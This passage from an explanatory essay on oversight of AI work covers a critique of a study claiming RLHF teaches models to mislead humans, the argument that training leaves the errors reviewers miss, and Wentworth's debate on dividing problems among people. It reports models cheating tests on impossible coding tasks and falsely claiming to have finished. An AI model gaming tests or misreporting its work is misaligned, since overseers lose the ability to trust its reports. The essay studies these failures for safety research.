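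However, the study's results may not be reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and its reward easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The study is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training makes models mislead people, though its programs still show what a misleading answer can look like.

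*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues more generally, without relying on this experiment, that if training rewards work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. The paper also cites test results from the developers of two models released in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but the paper predicts that catching them will get harder as agents take on work that is harder to check.

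Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more misleading answers when those answers are split into parts. The programming trial used ordinary bugs, and Wen and colleagues point out that most methods of helping checkers have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. A direct test would give people the same misleading programs with and without a split, mix in some correct programs, and withhold the hidden tests. It would also need to vary who makes the split, because a model that has learned to mislead people might also choose misleading function names.

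### Wentworth's case against dividing problems among people

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that people can divide most hard problems well. He mainly criticizes the proposal to solve a problem with a huge tree of people, or AI models that imitate them, who each work briefly on a small piece. He compares this to an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that real bureaucracies fail, even though most of their employees mean well, because it is hard to find good ways to divide new work and pass information between the pieces.

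One of his examples is a contract written by a business owner, who knows what the business needs, and a lawyer, who knows the law. He expects it to be worse than a contract written by one person who knows both. He also cites the experiment in which Ought had people take turns on programming puzzles. A participant told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the puzzle alone.

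Wentworth accepts that people can divide some problems well, as factories do with production lines. But a plan for making AI safe would involve many subproblems, and he thinks a single one that people can't divide could ruin it. A large tree could also favour persuasive messages over true ones, since people at each level choose what to pass upwards.

Wei Dai replied that many problems in real organisations arise because people want different things, whereas copies of one AI model could share a goal. Dai added that using more copies to coordinate the work would take few resources. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone shared a goal, and that they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

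Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that when every worker is a copy of the same model, developers need to work out a detailed method of cooperation only once, whereas an organisation has to teach it to each new employee. Wentworth partly accepted this, but wanted someone to test such methods with people before relying on them. Shah had predicted that the puzzle experiment would go badly because the turns were so short, and he thought the participants could have done much better by agreeing on a method beforehand.

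Another commenter pointed out that large companies do things no individual could. Wentworth agreed, but he was asking whether a group can succeed when each person does only a small piece of the work. An engineer's account in the same discussion suggests why that is difficult. Ten people can design a better product than one, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and only someone who understands both will think of it.

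This objection is strongest against schemes like Ought's, in which nobody sees the whole problem. It applies less to the programming trial, where one person could read every function of a finished program and move between them freely. Anyone who reads both the ferry timetable and the charging time can also easily find the conflict between them. When several people share the checking, it is probably worth the extra reading to make sure that, for every pair of parts, someone reads both.
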